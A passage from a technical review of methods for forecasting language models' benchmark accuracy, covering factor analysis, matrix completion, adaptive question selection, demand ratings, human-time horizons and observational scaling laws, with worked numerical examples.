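Zero-shot accuracy was harder to predict than accuracy with two or three examples. Scores often jump between zero examples and one, then rise more steadily, so results with fewer examples are a good guide to a three-example score, but few-shot results are a poor guide to a zero-shot score. When Ye and colleagues trained a predictor on one prompt setting at a time, zero-shot results were not clearly harder to predict, so the difference did not arise because zero-shot results are more erratic. None of the later studies in this section reports zero-shot results separately.

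The choice of visible tasks also mattered. BIG-bench Hard, a set of 24 difficult tasks that developers often use to evaluate new models, predicted the remaining tasks no better than 16 random tasks or 8 tasks chosen by a computer search.

### Keeping the target out of the estimate

Unlike Ye and colleagues, some researchers estimate a capability number for each model, using every benchmark except the target. They then use some of the models to learn how that number relates to accuracy on the target, and predict the other models' accuracy on it.

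The invented table from the start of the report shows what happens when information about the target leaks into the prediction. Suppose science is the target and a researcher wants to predict Model D's science score, which is 63%. The researcher measures each model's capability by averaging its general knowledge and mathematics scores, which gives 41, 57, 72 and 85 for Models A to D, and then fits a straight line from these averages to the science scores.

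| Procedure | Prediction for Model D | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Science and Model D both kept out | 52% | 11 points |
| Science scores included in the average | 55% | 8 points |
| Model D included when fitting the line | 59% | 4 points |

The second and third procedures look more accurate only because they use Model D's science score, which a forecaster would not have.

With factor analysis the leak is easier to miss, since every model in the table affects the weights that turn benchmark scores into factor scores. Zhu prevents this in *One Capability or Many?* by repeating the whole calculation for each part of the data:

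1. Remove the target benchmark, divide the models into five parts and set one part aside.
2. Using only the other four parts, calculate each benchmark's average and spread, and estimate the factors.
3. Apply the resulting weights to the models in the part set aside.
4. Learn a formula from the factors to the target on the four parts, and use it to predict the fifth.

The sign of a factor is arbitrary, so it can flip between rounds. Zhu therefore orients each factor so that higher values go with higher average scores, again using only the training models.

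### Model size and release date as common causes

Larger and newer models tend to score higher on almost every benchmark, which by itself makes scores correlate across benchmarks. Predictions can be based on this correlation, but they will be less useful for choosing between two models of the same size and age.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from the Open LLM Leaderboard on subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor that tracked the number of parameters. Kearns then fitted a curve of score against size for each subtask and examined what the curves left unexplained. According to Zhu's account of the thesis, this lowered the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

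A short calculation shows how much of the correlation size can account for. If size explains a share s of the variance in every subtask, removing its effect changes a correlation of r to

(r − s) ÷ (1 − s)

For the correlation to fall from 0.64 to 0.48, s has to be about 0.31. Size would then account for about half of the original correlation. A correlation of 0.48 is still enough for a strong general factor, so parameter count can't be the only reason the subtasks correlate. Models of the same size also differ in the amount and quality of their training data, for example.

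Kearns argues that existing methods each leave out something important. Factor analysis doesn't account for model size, so its factors tend to become stand-ins for size. Observational scaling laws, which predict a new task from the principal components of standard benchmarks, don't account for measurement error. If a model does unusually well on one benchmark by luck, part of that luck carries over into its principal components and then into the prediction for the new task.

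Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, uses a language model's size to help estimate its capabilities, then uses those capabilities to predict its scores, with an error term for whatever is specific to each test. Kearns reports that these capability estimates predicted left-out subtasks more accurately than estimates from principal components did.

The left-out subtasks came from the same collection as those used for fitting, so the results are only modest evidence that the method would work on an unrelated benchmark. The method also needs parameter counts, which developers of the strongest models mostly keep secret.

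Zhu used release date instead. The data come from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Artificial Analysis runs every model through the same harness. Zhu kept 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, but only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. The other eight cover knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and instruction following.

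Release date accounted for about half of the variance in the leading factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the time trend from each benchmark and repeated the factor analysis, the leading factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

Zhu fixed four hypotheses before looking at the data, and the results missed two of the thresholds. One required the share to fall by at least 15 percentage points, and it fell by 14.9. The 95% interval, which runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, matters more than the near miss. Zhu acknowledges basing the 15-point threshold on a misreading of Kearns's results. The share fell by 24.1 points when the data had one row per model instead of one per configuration.

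The other missed threshold concerned the economic benchmarks, which were supposed to form their own factor once the time trend was removed. Parallel analysis kept only one factor for the whole table. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one. But so did a hard coding test and a test of broad knowledge, and both loaded on it more heavily than two of the economic benchmarks, so even this exploratory result does not clearly separate economic tasks from the rest.

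### One average or several factors

Zhu then used the procedure above to test how well the other eleven benchmarks predict each of the four economic benchmarks. One of these, GDPval, is a rating based on comparisons between models' work rather than an accuracy, so the errors are in standard deviations of the target instead of percentage points.

| Information used by the predictor | Root mean squared error | R² |
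|---|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 0.741 | 0.459 |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 0.771 |
| First factor only | 0.950 | 0.110 |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 0.808 |
| Three factors plus facts about the model | 0.438 | 0.800 |

Release timing and scale predict nearly half of the variance without any test scores. The average score on the other benchmarks is a much better predictor, reducing the remaining squared error by 58%.

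Using three factors improves the predictions a little more. On a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error would fall from about 9.5 points to 8.7. Mean squared error fell by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055, so the improvement is probably real for models like these. With four or five factors, the reduction was nearly 0.06.

The R² of 0.11 is strangely low for the first factor, which is supposed to account for most of the common variance. Zhu doesn't explain it. According to an appendix, the factor's direction is poorly determined, but the resulting differences between computers were far too small to explain the low R².

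A more likely cause is the way Zhu calculated the factor scores for the prediction test. The three factors are strongly correlated, and the formula in the appendix roughly removes from each factor's score whatever the other two can predict. This removes much of the general capability they share. If there were only two factors, with a correlation of 0.7, and a benchmark depended equally on both, the first factor would account for 85% of the variance in the benchmark, but the part of that factor that the second can't predict would account for just 15%.

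If this is right, the R² of 0.11 is not evidence against a general factor. The first factor would also be a misleading baseline, because adding more factors would seem to raise R² from 0.11 to 0.81. Zhu's main comparison sensibly uses the average of the other benchmarks as the baseline instead.

#### Why tree-based methods gave the opposite result

The results in the table for the average and for three factors come from ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. Zhu also tried random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees. With these methods, three factors predicted all four economic benchmarks worse than the average did. The three-factor errors rose from about 0.5 standard deviations to roughly 0.7.

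Zhu points out that the tree methods were less accurate even with the average, and that they got worse with three inputs and only 96 configurations. The unusual factor scores may have made this harder. A linear formula can recover general capability by adding the three scores, but a decision tree splits the data on one score at a time, so it needs many more examples to approximate a sum. The extra factors may therefore still be useful despite the reversal, but a forecaster with little data could easily lose accuracy by using them.

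#### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Parallel analysis found only one factor, yet several factors predicted better than one average. The two tests have very different thresholds. The second dimension needed an eigenvalue above 1.57 to count as a factor under parallel analysis, but had only 0.91. (An eigenvalue measures how much variance a dimension covers, where 1 equals the variance of one benchmark.) In the prediction test, a dimension only had to reduce the error by more than chance would, and a reduction equal to 3.7% of a benchmark's variance was enough.

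Zhu found that three factors improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks by an average of 0.048, at least as much as for the economic ones. The gain is therefore evidence that one average misses something about models in general, not that economic tasks need a special ability. When predicting one economic benchmark, Zhu kept the other three as predictors, along with a second version of Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer's command line. Zhu did not run the harder test of leaving out all the related benchmarks at once.

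### Filling in a sparse table

Zhu could use only 96 of 421 configurations because the method needs complete rows. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built BenchPress to work with whatever scores a model has. About three-quarters of the cells in their table are empty.

BenchPress first converts percentage scores to log-odds, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. It then rescales each benchmark so that its known scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On this scale, its prediction for a missing score is

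model's average + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

where the two u values belong to the model and the two v values to the benchmark. The products correct for a model being better at some kinds of benchmark than others.

For example, suppose a model's known scores average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. On a benchmark with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 1.2 in log-odds, this average alone gives a prediction of 72%. If the correction adds 0.2 standard deviations, the prediction rises to 77%.

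Without the correction, the prediction has the same form as the one in the Rosetta Stone paper, with the benchmark's standard deviation as the slope and its mean setting the difficulty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the score table as two-dimensional, but BenchPress uses three numbers per model: the average and the two u values. It finds the u and v values by holding one set fixed while solving for the other, then swapping them and repeating.

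Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random half of each model's known scores, and BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.63 points. Several other methods had nearly the same error, though some left up to 40% of the cells blank. The result is therefore better evidence that the table has a simple structure than that BenchPress is the right algorithm. On a larger version of the table from August 2026, BenchPress's error was 4.43 points.

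A median gives little weight to large misses. The test is also fairly easy because it hides scattered scores instead of whole groups of related benchmarks. For example, if a model's score on one year's AIME mathematics contest is hidden, its score on another year's contest may still be visible.

Such close substitutes are common in the table. Of the 132 benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos could check, 127 had a correlation of at least 0.85 with some other benchmark, though some of these correlations were computed from only five models. Removing these substitutes made the predictions clearly less accurate, but removing every benchmark from the same category, such as mathematics, made no detectable difference. A researcher who wants to test prediction on a new kind of benchmark should therefore choose what to leave out by correlation as well as subject label.

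They also looked for a small set of benchmarks whose scores predict the rest. With five benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, the median error was 3.93 points. This figure understates the error because they chose the five using the same table they tested on, and counted the five known scores as predictions with no error.

#### Comparison with observational scaling laws

Observational scaling laws need a set of benchmarks with scores for nearly every model, which this table lacks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos created one in two ways. The median error was 5.94 points when they used the eight most common benchmarks and filled in the gaps, and 12.17 points when they filled in the entire table first.

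This mostly shows that the method is poorly suited to sparse data. It uses only the scores in its chosen block, while BenchPress uses all of a model's known scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that observational scaling laws are better suited to predicting a much stronger model from weaker ones.

#### Asking a language model to predict the scores

A language model can also act as the predictor. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the known scores of the target model and of the five models most similar to it, and asked it to estimate the missing score. One version of the prompt used the real names of the models and benchmarks, and the other replaced them with neutral labels.

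| Predictor | Names | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Visible | 3.50 points |
| GPT-5.5 | Hidden | 4.70 points |
| BenchPress | Not used | 4.63 points |

GPT-5.5 was about as accurate as BenchPress when the names were hidden. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute its higher accuracy with visible names to knowledge of the models and benchmarks from its training data. That data may include some of the exact scores being predicted, which would make the test invalid.

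But names can also provide legitimate information. Someone who knows that a benchmark tests coding, and that Claude models tend to be good at coding, can forecast a score better without having seen it. The experiment can't separate this explanation from memorisation. A test on scores published after GPT-5.5's training ended could, since GPT-5.5 could not have memorised them.

### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 questions

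BenchPress predicts a benchmark score from other benchmark scores. A tester can save more money by giving a new model a few well-chosen questions and predicting the rest of its results from the answers. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called WILD to test this in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. It contains 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks in 27 benchmarks. Every model answered every question in the same evaluation framework, so no answers are missing.

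They fitted their formula on 55 models and tested it on the other ten, and repeated this for 20 random splits. Each test model answered questions from one group of tasks, and the formula then predicted its accuracy on a different group. The chance of a right answer is

P = σ(a(g + k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − b))

where a and b are the question's slope and difficulty, as before. The model's general capability, g, counts equally in every question's sum. The two additional skills, θ₁ and θ₂, have weights k₁ and k₂ that vary from question to question. The fitting procedure also penalises errors made when predicting from g alone. This keeps the general capability useful when a model has answered only a few questions.

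A computer uses the previous answers to choose each new question, picking the one expected to most reduce the uncertainty of the predictions on the target tasks. With questions drawn from a pool of 16 tasks, the average error on 112 other tasks was below 7 percentage points after 16 questions and below 6 after 128.

Noise in the target scores explains only a small part of this error. Krumdick and colleagues measured accuracy on 128 questions per task, which gives a standard error of up to 4.4 points. If the errors are roughly normal, removing that much noise would lower an average error of 7 points to about 6.

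With fewer than about 32 questions, the additional skills improved little on the ordinary formula with a single capability. With 128, they lowered the average error on every task. With 1,024, a separate regression for each target task was more accurate than either formula. The small benefit with few questions fits Zhu's experience with the tree methods, where extra dimensions made the predictions worse because there was too little data to use them well.

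Choosing questions by how much information they provide per token, the unit in which developers charge for text, reduced the cost further. The number of tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points fell from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing the cheapest questions regardless of information worked much worse.

The target tasks in this test were also "unseen" only in a limited sense. The 55 training models had answered the questions in those tasks, so the questions' difficulties were already known. Krumdick and colleagues also divided the tasks at random, without keeping each benchmark's tasks together. One subject from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, could be in the visible group while another was in the target group. The error would probably be larger than 7 points on a benchmark with a new format.

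The main results also exclude models that reason at length before answering, which now include most of the strongest ones. A small check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16 tasks found no clear loss of accuracy when it reasoned, but one model is not enough to establish whether this holds for others.

### Gains over a plain average

The simplest baseline for these predictors gives every model the same predicted score, such as the benchmark's average or median. The next simplest uses the plain average of a model's scores on the other benchmarks as its capability.

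| Data | Same guess for every model | Plain average of the model's scores | Several dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu's economic benchmarks (standard deviations) | About 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| BenchPress table, May 2026 (points) | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| HELM leaderboard (points) | 4.1 | Not reported | 2.9 |
| Every Eval Ever, a public collection of results (points) | 7.0 | Not reported | 2.9 |

The first row gives root mean squared errors and the other rows give median errors, so errors should be compared only within a row. Compared with the plain average, using several dimensions lowers the error by 9% in Zhu's data and by about 43% in the BenchPress table.

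The difference probably has more to do with the tables than with the models' abilities. Zhu's table is complete, so every average covers the same benchmarks. In the BenchPress table, developers have tested mostly strong models on the newest and hardest benchmarks. A strong model may not stand out on these because its competitors are strong too, and its plain average then understates its ability. Zhu also fitted a new line from the average to each target, which corrects for an offset or a wrong spread, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos used the average without adjustment. BenchPress can also often use the score from a benchmark very similar to the missing one, which an average dilutes with dozens of other scores.

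Another of their results supports this explanation. With log-odds, the median percentage error was 11.8% for the plain average and 7.8% for BenchPress. Non-negative matrix factorisation, fitting just one dimension to the whole table, had an error of 10.1%. Estimating a single capability properly may therefore account for about two fifths of BenchPress's improvement over the plain average, although the methods also differ in other ways.

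When a table has few gaps, a forecaster can start with the plain average, fit it to the target benchmark and expect only a small gain from more complicated methods. The plain average is a weak baseline for a sparse table, so beating it is not good evidence that models have several separate abilities. A fairer comparison would fit a single-capability method as carefully as the one with more dimensions.

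## Tests where difficulty is measured independently of the models

Most of the methods so far, including the one by Krumdick and colleagues, need other models' results on the target benchmark. They therefore can't forecast accuracy on a new task, because they can't estimate its difficulty until models have attempted it. Even then, they can't determine the difficulty of a question that every model has failed, since any high enough value fits the failures about equally well.

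There are several ways around this, which differ in what they require for a new question:

| Source of the difficulty | Needed for a new question | Do models have to attempt it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Models' results | Marked answers from many models | Yes |
| Ratings of what the question demands | A language model or person with a rubric | No |
| The wording of the question | A program that processes the text | No |
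| Human working time | Several skilled people, timed | No |

A forecaster still needs the model's graded answers to other questions to estimate its capability. Another approach looks for warning signs in the model's ungraded answers to the new task, without using a difficulty score.

### Rating what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replaced the single difficulty number with 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two, atypicality and volume, measure how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. In this method, called ADeLe, a language model uses a rubric with three example questions per level to rate every question from 0 to 5 on each scale, where 5 means "5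 or above". Zhou and colleagues applied it to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings.

Atypicality matters because a model may have memorised a familiar question. Volume matters because many easy steps make a question hard. If a model gets a simple addition right 95% of the time, it gets ten in a row right only 60% of the time, assuming independent errors. Ten additions are therefore much harder than one, though they require no better arithmetic. A nineteenth number, unguessability, corresponds to the guessing floor in the logistic formula.

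Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 models from three families, including some that reason at length before answering. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which describes the version later published in *Nature*, defines a model's ability on each scale as the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success. The Rasch formula defines capability the same way, but here the rubric defines the levels, so a model's ability stays the same when other models are added to or removed from the dataset.

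One of the paper's examples is a logic puzzle. Every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. What follows about A and E? (Nothing does.) The procedure has three steps:

1. The rating model assigns the puzzle a level on every scale, perhaps 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's beliefs.
2. The researcher compares these levels with the abilities of the model under test. Suppose its logical reasoning is 3.2 and its success follows a logistic curve with a slope of 1.5. On this scale alone, its chance is σ(1.5 × (3.2 − 4)), or 23%. A model with an ability of 4.5 would have a 68% chance.
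3. A trained predictor combines all the levels and the unguessability into one probability. It has learned from the model's answers to other rated questions how much each demand affects that model.

Using separate scales can reverse a prediction. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 facing a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The average ability (2.25) exceeds the average demand (1.25), which suggests the model will succeed. Comparing each ability with the matching demand suggests it will fail, because the second ability is two levels too low.

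The trained predictor did better than predictors based on numerical representations of the question text and those based on a fine-tuned language model. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks left out of its training. According to Microsoft, it is about 88% accurate at predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will succeed on new tasks.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the models succeed. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, always predicting success is 80% accurate. The 88% also doesn't measure the error in a predicted score. If the predictor misjudges 12% of questions, its count of right answers can be off by anything from 0 to 12 percentage points, depending on how far the mistakes cancel out. The error on any one benchmark in the set could be larger. For predicting a benchmark score, well-calibrated probabilities matter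 more than accuracy on individual questions.

A forecaster can also use the ratings to judge how demanding a benchmark is, rather than relying on its name. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another with higher demands. Difficulty inferred from scores could also reflect this difference, but only after models had taken both tests.

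A possible weakness is that the rater is a language model. Zhou and colleagues checked its ratings against people's and found good agreement, but language models are not reliable judges of difficulty in general. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) had ten models rate 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school exam, whose official difficulties come from students' answers. Even the best models ranked the questions only moderately well. The models also tended to underestimate difficulty, and did much worse on questions with images, which they received as text descriptions.

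ADeLe may avoid some of these problems because its rubrics require narrower judgements than "how hard is this?". Its trained predictor can also correct for a rater that always scores one level too low, but it can't recover the right order if the rater confuses easy questions with hard ones.

### Maps of required skills

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, used a simpler kind of rating. They listed 35 mathematical skills, and a language model marked which ones each question requires. Experts reviewed the list and checked a tenth of the markings. Using results from 41 models on three mathematics benchmarks, the method predicted whether a model would answer a new question correctly with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks.

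A yes-or-no marking doesn't record how much of a skill a question needs. For example, solving 2x = 6 and solving a competition problem may both require algebra. The formula therefore also gives each question a difficulty and a slope, both estimated from models' answers. A question that no model has attempted can be placed on the skill map but has no difficulty estimate, so the AUC figures don't show how well the map would work alone.

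The evidence that the 35 skills are distinct is also limited. Estimates of the same skill from two different benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.66, but estimates of different skills would probably be correlated too, because of the general factor. Comparing skills the way Desai and colleagues compared concepts would help test whether they are distinct.

### Predicting from the question text

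Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, used no ratings at all. A small language model turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. A second program converts the embedding into a few features, f₁, f₂ and so on, and the chance of a right answer is

P = σ(α + u₁f₁ + u₂f₂ + …)

where α is the model's baseline and each u is its strength on one feature. The data covered 11 scenarios, or types of task, from the public evaluation collection HELM. Shang and colleagues trained the formula on 80% of the questions in one scenario, then tested it on the remaining questions and on other scenarios.

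They ranked models by their predicted probability of answering a given question correctly, and ranked questions by the predicted probability that a given model would answer them correctly. Both rankings worked well within a scenario. Across scenarios, the ranking of models still worked in some cases, but the ranking of questions was much closer to chance.

Only the ranking of questions depends on difficulty. A predictor can rank models on a question without using its text, by assuming that stronger models are more likely to be right. The cross-scenario results therefore support using a capability number, but they are little evidence that this method can measure the difficulty of an unfamiliar kind of question.

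The reported AUC values also overstate typical performance, because they are the 90th percentile over questions or models. If 60 models attempt each question and 5 get it wrong, even random predictions would have an AUC above 0.67 on about a tenth of the questions.

### Signals in a model's unmarked answers

A user who already has a model and a new task may only want to know whether the model will do well on that task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2025) studied this question for tabular data on subjects such as medicine, finance and transport. The model reads one row as text, with no solved examples, and estimates the chance of an outcome. The study covered four models and 316 tasks from 31 datasets, and measured success by AUC. GPT-4o mini's median AUC was 0.72, and its scores ranged from below chance to above 0.9.

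They compared three kinds of signal that are available before anyone knows the right answers:

- **Self-assessment.** The researchers described the task and had the model predict its own AUC or rate its confidence. This was a comparatively unreliable guide.
- **The pattern of predictions.** They looked at how varied or extreme the model's estimates were across the rows. Some measures of this kind were strongly related to success. A model that gives everyone a 30% chance, for example, cannot rank anybody and has an AUC of 0.5.
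- **Success on other columns.** They removed a known column from the table, had the model predict it from the rest, and used its success as a guide to the column of interest.

The third signal is risky because a model's success varies greatly within a dataset. A model that predicts people's income well from a survey may predict their health badly from the same survey. For GPT-4o mini, only 19% of the variance in AUC was between datasets. Knowing its average AUC on a dataset would therefore reduce the typical error in predicting its AUC on a new column by about 10%, since √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9.

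Some of this variation arises because some outcomes are hard for any method to predict. To adjust for this, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues divided each AUC by that of XGBoost, a standard program that they trained on the right answers. The share of variance between datasets rose to 53%, so the model seems better suited to some subjects than others. But a forecaster can't make this adjustment for a new task without the right answers.

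AUC also doesn't detect when estimates are consistently too high or too low, as the models' were on many tasks. A model could therefore rank people perfectly and still misclassify most of them at a 50% cut-off.

### Human working time as difficulty

Most of METR's task difficulties come from timing people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure for its set of 228 software tasks. Several engineers attempt each task, typically about four, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's value instead. Each model then attempts the tasks several times, working on its own, and a logistic curve relates its success to the human time t:

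log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

The 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports for leading models, is 2^(α/β) in this formula. GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes. With an invented slope of β = 0.6, its predictions would be:

| Human time | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 16 minutes | 64 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 77% | 50% | 23% | 8% |

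On a new benchmark with equal numbers of these four kinds of task, GPT-4's predicted accuracy would be 40%. This forecast requires timing people on the new tasks, but not running any model on them.

Nguyen and Fithian tested such predictions on tasks left out of the fit. They divided METR's 79 groups of related tasks into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. They predicted a model's chance of success on a left-out task from how long the task takes humans and how the model did on other tasks, so this is close to the stronger kind of unseen-benchmark test. However, the left-out tasks came from the same collection of software tasks as the others, and they measured errors on single attempts, not the point error for a whole benchmark.

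They also replaced the straight line in log₂(t) with a flexible curve shared by all the models, which improved the average score on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, because the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are therefore about equally hard for models, and the predictions of 50% and 23% in the table should be much closer together. For the same reason, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 takes a much smaller gain in capability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

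#### How reliable are the human times?

The human times are least reliable for long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR, where Cotra works, has few very long tasks and more often has to estimate their times than measure them. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in the human times could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but cannot rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

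*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if all the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other. With the slope used in the table, a shift of that size would change a forecast of 50% to 33% or 67%.

However, an error that affects every task equally doesn't change the accuracy forecast. If all the times are twice as long as they should be, the model's horizon also doubles, so its ratio to the length of a new task stays the same. The forecast goes wrong when the new tasks have a different bias from the old ones, for example because faster workers attempted them.

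#### Beyond software tasks

A time horizon also depends on whether the model writes out its reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured horizons on 43 benchmarks for models that answer without doing so, and GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. The tasks differ from METR's, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a forecaster can't use a horizon of several hours from software work to predict accuracy on questions that a model answers immediately.

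The time humans need for a task predicts models' success less well in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found a low correlation between the two on questions about videos, and another study with a similar result for a broad range of paid work. A single difficulty number might still describe these tasks well if it were based on something other than human time.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. For instance, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

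One likely reason is that developers can train models more easily on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Two tasks may each take a person eight hours, but a model may be much more likely to succeed at the one with checkable answers. A forecast based only on human time would give both the same chance of success.

### Linking models' results to human time

Timing skilled people is expensive, so Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimated human time from models' results instead. They fitted the logistic formula, with a slope, to results on 170 METR tasks and four other benchmarks, which cover software repair, machine learning, professional work and cybersecurity. For the METR tasks, they then fitted a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time. The line had an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplied human time by about 2.26. They used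 this line to estimate human times for the other benchmarks.

The high R² partly reflects the wide range of METR's tasks, from single steps on a computer to research projects that take hours. If one standard deviation in human time were a factor of 16, estimates of human time would still typically be off by a factor of more than 3 with an R² of 0.81. An R² this high is also compatible with the flat stretch Nguyen and Fithian found, because that stretch covers only a small part of the range.

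Forecasting accuracy requires predicting difficulty from human time, and reversing the line would exaggerate the differences between tasks. On the reversed line, a task that takes people ten times as long is 2.8 units harder. The best linear prediction multiplies this by R², which gives 2.3 units. If a model has a 50% chance of solving the shorter task and the slope is 1, its predicted chance of solving the longer task is then 9%, instead of the 6% predicted from the reversed line.

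BRIDGE is still circular, because it needs models' results on every new benchmark. Liu and colleagues had to leave out the cybersecurity tasks that no model had solved, because estimates of those tasks' difficulty would be unreliable. Those are the tasks for which an independent measure of difficulty would be most useful. For forecasting, the study is mainly valuable as evidence that the time humans take on METR's tasks agrees fairly well with how difficult the tasks are for models.

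### Questions that are easy for people

If difficulty for people carried over perfectly to models, a model that solves hard mathematics would almost never fail a question that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, in groups of four close variants. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

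The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

These failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general because of how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They built each group from a starting question that five models had attempted four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. If every model has the same chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that a question passes this filter is:

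| Chance of a right answer on each try | Chance that the question passes the filter |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2% |
| 98% | 33% |
| 90% | 88% |

Suppose there are 1,000 easy questions. Models have a 99.9% chance of success on 950 of them and a 90% chance on the other 50, so their overall accuracy is 99.4%. About 19 questions from the larger group and 44 from the smaller one pass the filter. On those 63 questions, accuracy is only 93%.

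Kelly and colleagues also required that a failure look absurd for such a capable model, which further favours questions on which people and models differ. Because all the questions are easy for people, they cover too narrow a range of human difficulty to show how closely difficulty for people is related to difficulty for models. Measuring that would require questions from the full range of human difficulty, chosen without looking at models' answers.

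The benchmark's filter favours questions that models get wrong, but the failures are still real. A single failure on a question that people find easy is enough to show that difficulty for people can't fully determine difficulty for models. Even with this filter, the best models answered nearly all the questions correctly on a single try. If a task is easy for people, that is therefore a good sign that a strong model will be accurate, though a weaker one when the task depends on visual detail or the model has to be right every time.

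## Tests on stronger and later models

Forecasts are most useful, and hardest to make, for models stronger than any tested so far. If the data include both weaker and stronger models than the target, their results limit how wrong the prediction can be. The prediction for a model stronger than all of them depends on the curve continuing past the last data point.

Even when the curve has the right shape, a small error in its slope matters more with distance. Suppose a forecaster fits a straight line that relates capability to the log-odds of accuracy for n models, which scatter around the line with a standard deviation of s. The standard error of the prediction for a new model is

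s × √(1 + 1/n + d² ÷ D)

where d is the new model's distance from the average capability, and D is the sum of the squared distances of the fitted models. With five models at capabilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and s = 0.3, the standard error is 0.33 for a new model at 0, 0.38 at 2, 0.50 at 4 and 0.66 at 6.

This formula assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data. It leaves out the risk that the true curve has another shape there, since curves that fit the data equally well can diverge outside it. It also leaves out the risk that a new way of training models changes how scores on old benchmarks relate to accuracy on the target.

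### Observational scaling laws

An ordinary scaling law predicts a model's performance from its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. This is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, or 8.4 × 10²² for Meta's Llama-2 7B. Such laws usually cover a single model family, because families differ in how much they gain from the same compute. BigScience's BLOOM used 4.6 times as much training compute as Llama-2 7B but scored 31% on MMLU, compared with 44% for Llama-2 7B. Most families have only three to five models, too few to fit a reliable curve.

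Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to pool the families. They put a few capability numbers between compute and accuracy, and estimate these from scores on standard benchmarks. For a model from family f with training compute C, the equations are

S = θ_f × log(C) + ν_f

score on benchmark i, relative to its average = γᵢ · S

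log-odds of accuracy on the target task = β · S + α

Here S is a list of three capability numbers, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The weights γᵢ come from a principal component analysis of the benchmark scores. The values β and α come from fitting an S-shaped curve to the scores of models already tested on the target task. Ruan and colleagues also allow for a guessing floor of up to 20%, though the best fit usually had none.

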